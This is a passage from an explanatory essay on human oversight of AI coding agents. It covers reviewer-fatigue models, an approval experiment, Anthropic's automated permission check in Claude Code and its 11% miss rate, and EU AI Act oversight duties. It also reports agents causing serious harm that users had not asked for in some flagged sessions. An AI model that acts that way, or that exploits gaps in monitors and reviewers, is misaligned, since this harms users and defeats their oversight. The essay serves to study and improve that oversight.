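Turan ran the model on 125 sample actions, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 22% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 39% of the dangerous ones.

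Turan's result comes from a model, not a study of people. Turan chose the rate at which the reviewer tires, and given that rate, it is unsurprising that sending the reviewer everything can backfire. The model also gives the reviewer no breaks, although rest restored detection in Mackworth's experiments.

The benefit of sending fewer requests depends heavily on how well the guard sorts dangerous actions from safe ones. If the guard in the example were no better than chance, only four of the 40 actions it sent would be dangerous, and about 6.2 of the ten dangerous actions would get through. Sending everything would then be safer, since even an exhausted reviewer catches 20%.

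In Turan's model, reviewers catch every dangerous command at first, but Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early in a session. If real reviewers miss most dangerous commands from the beginning, showing them fewer requests will help less than the model implies.

Yan's experiment also suggests that people don't necessarily review requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most of the decisions for later. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected. The groups were small, though, and Yan added people to this one after the random assignment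 had ended.

Anthropic has acted on the idea that people should review less. In August 2026 it made the automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that this is better than constant requests for permission but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test got through the check. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

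The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't prove that the check caused the difference, but it also doesn't suggest that manual approval is safer.

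### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including agents that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Coding agents usually aren't classed as high-risk.

Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that build these systems, which must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

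Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers.

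Neither article sets a measurable standard of attention. UN Regulation No 171 requires a car to warn a driver within five seconds of the driver looking away, but the AI Act doesn't limit how many decisions an overseer may face in an hour or set a minimum share of errors they must catch. The closest it comes to a number is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a deployer could give one trained person 500 approvals a day and argue that it had complied.

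The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little on its own. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about problems with agents approved more actions without close review than other developers did.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that rules like these barely address whether an overseer can realistically meet them at each decision. They draw on a broader argument by Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people to do things that research suggests they can't, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes.

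More seriously, Green argues that such policies can make matters worse. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can point to the person who checks the algorithm's decisions, and the public feels safer than it should. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, much as Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works in practice.

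Weak oversight is still better than none, and even Anthropic's testers stopped 143 dangerous commands. But this answers Green's objection only if the system would have run anyway. If people accept the system because they were promised human review, weak oversight should be compared with not using the system at all, and the objection still applies.

The AI Act requires the builder to make effective oversight possible and the deployer to provide competent people, so the whole burden doesn't fall on the overseer. A regulator could hold both the builder and the deployer responsible when oversight fails. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers and deployers to do more, such as adding pauses at important decisions, rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. They think better design can improve poor oversight, which fits the evidence that people reject plans more readily than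 commands and catch more faults after seeing what they missed.

That reply depends on regulators asking for detection rates, which the Act doesn't explicitly require. Without them, oversight could count as "effective" just because somebody clicked a button. Measuring detection rates need not take long, since Yan's participants each needed only about 11 minutes.
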